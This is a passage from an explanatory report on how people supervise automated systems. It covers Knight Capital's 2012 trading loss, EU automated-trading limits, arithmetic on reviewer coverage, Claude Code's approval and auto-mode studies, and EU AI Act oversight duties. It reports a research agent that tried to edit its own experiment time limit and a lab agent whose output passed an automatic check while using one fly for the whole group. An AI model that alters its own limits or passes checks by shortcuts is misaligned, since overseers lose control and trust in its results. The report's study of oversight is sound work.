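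Training for new failures is harder still, because instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The life-support simulation had only nine possible faults, each with its own symptoms, so a careful student could look up the evidence against most wrong diagnoses. Real supervisors may have no such evidence. Bainbridge thought that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She also considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. To test her advice, researchers could train one group on many different faults and drill another on a few, then give both groups a fault that neither had seen.

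## How people supervise trading software and AI agents in practice

Volunteers in the life-support experiments could look up the evidence before accepting the computer's diagnosis. Someone who supervises trading software can't check each trade this way, because the software can make thousands of trades while a person reads one alert. AI agents fall in between, because some of their steps can wait for a person's approval.

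### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes trading shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

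The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that began that morning. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no marker) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

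SMARS ran on eight servers. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody noticed because Knight didn't require a second person to check. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the flag made the eighth run Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

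Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC considered them a chance to fix the fault in time. That is easier to see in hindsight, since "disabled" hardly suggests that an old function is about to start trading. The SEC also didn't report how many other automatic messages the same people received.

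Senior staff saw the problem as soon as the market opened, when positions began piling up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. But their monitoring screen gave no alarms, didn't show the limit for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

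Knight's staff had 45 minutes to respond, compared with seconds in Tempe, and they noticed the problem at the start. They lost the time trying to work out the cause. If the positions grew evenly, by about $150 million a minute, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited them to a ninth of their final size. The technicians could have disconnected it without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so. They may also have hesitated because SMARS carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and switching it off would have stopped genuine orders too.

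The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Training could have helped, because it would only have had to teach and rehearse who may disconnect the system and when. A firm can safely stop an order router before diagnosing the fault, since the firm keeps the positions it has and adds no more. Stopping first doesn't suit every machine, as the Ethiopian crew's early use of the cutout switches showed.

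Even a well-rehearsed team would have taken a minute or two to act, and software could have acted much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the trades had been evenly spaced, they would have passed the limit in about one second. A simple comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would also have revealed the fault.

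Knight had missed an earlier opportunity to find such gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The SEC faulted Knight's controls because the rule applies to firms. Its order does not name the technician who missed the server or the people who tried to fix the problem.

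### Limits that software enforces

EU rules on automated trading now require most of the safeguards that Knight lacked. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), people make decisions in advance and software carries them out.

| Safeguard | What people decide beforehand | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders | The highest acceptable price deviation, value, size and number of messages | Blocks or cancels orders outside the limits |
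| Limit on repetition | How many times a strategy may run | Switches the system off at that number until a designated person switches it back on |
| Alerts | Which signs of trouble to look for | Warns staff within five seconds |
| Kill function | Who may use it, and when | Cancels any or all orders that haven't yet been executed |

At Knight's pace, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in the five seconds the regulation allows before an alert. Alerts can therefore notify people of a problem, but automatic limits have to contain the damage. The kill function can't reverse completed trades. A faulty program may also keep sending new orders after the function is used, so the regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut the program down.

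The trader in charge of each program still has to monitor it, as does a risk-control team that doesn't report to that trader. If a firm wants to send an order that its own limits have blocked, it can do so only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked the order and a designated person has approved it. People therefore use their judgement on the few orders where there is time for it. This is a practical version of the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux suggest for AI agents.

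The training requirements are looser than those for airline pilots. Firms must employ enough people who understand the trading systems, the strategies and the firm's legal obligations, and must keep these employees' skills up to date and evaluate them regularly. But each firm decides which skills are necessary, and there is no common syllabus, exam or minimum number of practice hours. Firms must train staff in their emergency arrangements, including those for shutting down a program, and test these arrangements every year. They must also check that their systems can handle twice the peak traffic of the previous six months.

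The regulation gives no evidence of how many errors these measures prevent, and like the rules for pilots and train drivers, it exempts no group that could be used for comparison. The main argument for automatic limits is arithmetic, and it is stronger than usual here because nobody can review 1,500 trades a second.

Limits can still fail if they don't cover the right actions. Knight had a rule that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. Trading firms can measure their risk in dollars or shares, but an AI agent may do serious harm with one action, such as deleting a database, so its limits have to specify which kinds of action need approval as well as how many actions it may take.

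The software must also be unable to change its own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes tests of an agent that Sakana AI built to automate scientific research. The testers had set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it should have shortened the experiments.

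### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose an AI agent takes 400 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. The person can check 120 an hour, or 30%. If the agent takes one harmful action, the reviewer has a 0.3 chance of seeing it. If it takes three, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The same person might supervise five such agents. All the figures are invented.

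| | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 400 | 2,000 |
| Share that one person can check | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of seeing a single harmful action | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Chance of seeing at least one of three | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Chance of seeing all three | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

This reviewer never takes a break, picks actions at random and recognises every harmful one, so real reviewers would do worse. Checking a sample works best against a mistake that the agent keeps repeating, because the reviewer only has to see it once to stop it. It offers little protection against a single disastrous action, and if the check comes after that action has taken effect, it helps only when somebody can undo the harm.

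Training people to check faster has a limited effect. If a course cut each check from 30 seconds to 20, coverage would rise from 30% to 45% for one agent, but only from 6% to 9% for five. Choosing what to check helps much more. If a filter flagged a tenth of all actions, including 90% of the harmful ones, one person taking 30 seconds per check could check every flagged action from three agents and see 90% of the harmful actions. With five agents, the person could check 60% of the flagged actions and see 54% of the harmful ones. However, the person would never see the harmful actions that the filter missed.

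Reviewers on software teams already have to keep up with much more work. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose output had doubled. If output doubles and review time stays the same, reviewers must either halve the share of work they review properly or spend half as long on each review.

### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether AI agents could do ordinary research tasks. They describe three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring the work as it happens, and steering the agent by setting its instructions and permissions before it begins.

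**Auditing.** One task used recordings of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed, then average across the flies. It produced a neat file with numbers inside the permitted range, so an automatic check marked it correct. When the researchers went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", since that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

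Anyone who checked only the answer would have missed this. To catch it, a reviewer had to know why biologists measure every fly and read the record of the agent's work, which can be long. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour, as long as sixty of the 30-second checks in the example above.

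**Monitoring.** Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate as a fly walks. If one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Much like a train driver's landmark, the plot let him see at a glance whether the analysis was going as it should.

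It couldn't reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that passed data between them without allowing for this would attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look reasonable. The team also reviewed the agents after their runs instead of watching them continuously, so the example shows what a good cue looks like but not whether people can use it in real time.

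The team also debated how much to tell the agent. With short instructions, the agent chose its own method and sometimes chose the wrong one. Detailed instructions prevented some mistakes, but the scientist had to do much of the thinking, and a successful run was weaker evidence of the agent's own ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost less to run.

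Passi and Singh argue that supervisors can usefully step in only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. In the products they observed, companies mostly provided ways to step in, such as a pause button, and did much less to help users know when to use them. Passi and Singh want employers to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent, which is much the same as what Knight's staff needed.

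The study is good evidence about the kinds of mistakes agents can make and why reviewers miss them, but it can't show how common those mistakes are, because Passi and Singh chose a few cases from one team. That team's job was to look for agents' errors, and it had time to do so. Someone using an agent to finish work before a deadline would probably look less closely.

### Asking people to approve every action

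Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the approval fatigue this caused. The company then built "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its Claude Code product approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, but reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since most commands are probably harmless, and people can easily disagree with a plan that isn't dangerous. But many users had stopped using approvals altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

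To test attention directly, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Combining the published figures gives this breakdown:

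| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most for anyone who wants a person as a second line of defence. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Adding the testers' checks to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

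Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment is strong evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard, because every tester faced a real choice and the gap was very large. There are three reasons to be careful with the exact numbers. The testers were working on code that wasn't their own, so they had less to lose. Anthropic ran the study to support a change in its product. It also didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked, which matters because a filter that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command.

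A second comparison is weaker because users chose their own approval mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Auto mode follows the same principle as the trading rules. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers may well do better there than the testers did, since such changes are rarer and reviewers know what is at stake, but the study didn't test this. The study found that people do poorly without preparation, but it had no group that received training first, so it doesn't show how much training would help.

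### Whether supervision makes people worse at supervising

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They add that the agent could get worse too. Companies often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and is easy to skim, training will favour plans like that, which will be harder to check properly. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a working product.

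They propose remedies for the companies that build agents and those that use them.

- **Training.** People would regularly do the underlying work without AI, learn what kinds of mistakes to expect, and learn to recognise when their own attention is fading.
- **Rotation.** Employers would enforce breaks, move people between tasks, and split long or high-risk supervision into shifts.
- **Friction.** The system would make the user think at important moments, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the agent's recommendation, or by asking what evidence would change their mind.
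- **Planted errors.** Employers would insert known mistakes into the agent's work. A reviewer who misses them would take a break, change tasks or retrain.

Most of these ideas have some support from other fields. Training with visible failures made volunteers check an automated aid more carefully, and a period of manual work improved monitoring in the engine experiment. But Mitchell and colleagues didn't test their proposals on people supervising AI agents.

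Friction also slows review. If an extra question doubled a 30-second check to a minute, the reviewer of one agent would see 15% of its actions instead of 30%. Friction makes sense only for the few actions that could do serious damage. Results from planted errors can mislead employers too. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will miss three in a row one time in eight, so a rule requiring retraining after three straight misses would often apply to competent people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

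Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine gives users something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. These points explain why adapting may be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the evidence they give of lasting decline comes from users' own reports and from early studies.

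Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools such as clearer records and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that users seldom read them closely. Better tools also can't fix a shift that is too long.

The last objection is that AI systems will become reliable enough to need no supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training AI systems on people's approval can't make them reliable if people approve carelessly. Passi and Singh think that more reliable agents may even be harder to supervise, because people become complacent. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two publications aren't independent.

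### The case for experienced users

The opposing view is that people learn to supervise agents better by approving fewer individual steps and intervening at better moments. The main evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
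| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed their method and now let the agent work, interrupting when something goes wrong, while beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt. It thinks good supervision means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners.

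The rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users correct the agent more often overall. Beginners can also stop it by refusing a request, while someone who approves everything automatically can only interrupt it. If a turn contained five requests (an invented number) and a user refused 3% of them, which matches Anthropic's later figure for all users, the user would refuse at least one request in about 14% of turns, before counting any interruptions.

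Only some interruptions catch a mistake. Anthropic used its own AI system to classify the reasons for them. According to that classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The comparison also has a selection problem, like the one with pilots' hours in type. Everyone in it had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user. People who had a bad experience may have quit long before reaching that many.

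Some evidence from Anthropic's own staff suggests that less intervention can go with better results. From August to December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Anthropic's models and product were improving during those months, so the staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

Both sides could be right, because a programmer can learn where an agent tends to go wrong in a few months, while the loss of programming skill that worries Mitchell and colleagues could take years. Anthropic's data cover too short a period to show such a loss, and they record what users did but not whether the agent's final work was correct.

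### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 4 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, in its original form, requires companies that make or use AI systems to do what they reasonably can to give their staff enough "AI literacy" for the work. The requirement began to apply in February 2025 and covers all kinds of AI systems, but does not prescribe a course or test.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants, decide who gets a loan or control critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the maker to build the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, decide against using it, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

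The requirement for authority and support is important because Knight's technicians could presumably have disconnected SMARS but had no rule telling them to. But the Act doesn't specify how much training is necessary or how an employer should test it, so a company could technically comply with Article 26 by giving a one-hour presentation, at least until regulators or courts require more. The high-risk categories also exclude much of what agents do now. An agent that writes ordinary business software will usually fall outside them, even though it can delete a company's data.

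The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

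*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that Articles 4 and 14 of the Act largely assume that overseers stay competent, even though the AI system takes over the work that maintained their skills. It recommends that overseers regularly practise without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, and show that they can override it. This would be a stricter standard than attending a course.

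Others think the law gives companies a reason to appoint an overseer in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* (2026) that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that adds a person to the process may therefore have fewer obligations to the people affected, even if that person approves every decision. European regulators insist that the person's involvement be meaningful, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it is.

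Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI made worse decisions on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and better than the person alone when the person was better. A person with AI may still do better than the same person without it, but the result counts against the idea that a person automatically adds safety to a system that is already better than they are.

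Nobody seems to have shown that training under Article 4 or 26 makes people better at catching an AI system's mistakes. The high-risk duties haven't started, so there is no record of their effects. The closest evidence comes from the life-support experiments, which had only nine possible faults. A bank employee who reviews loan decisions faces far more possible errors and may not find out for years which approvals were wrong.
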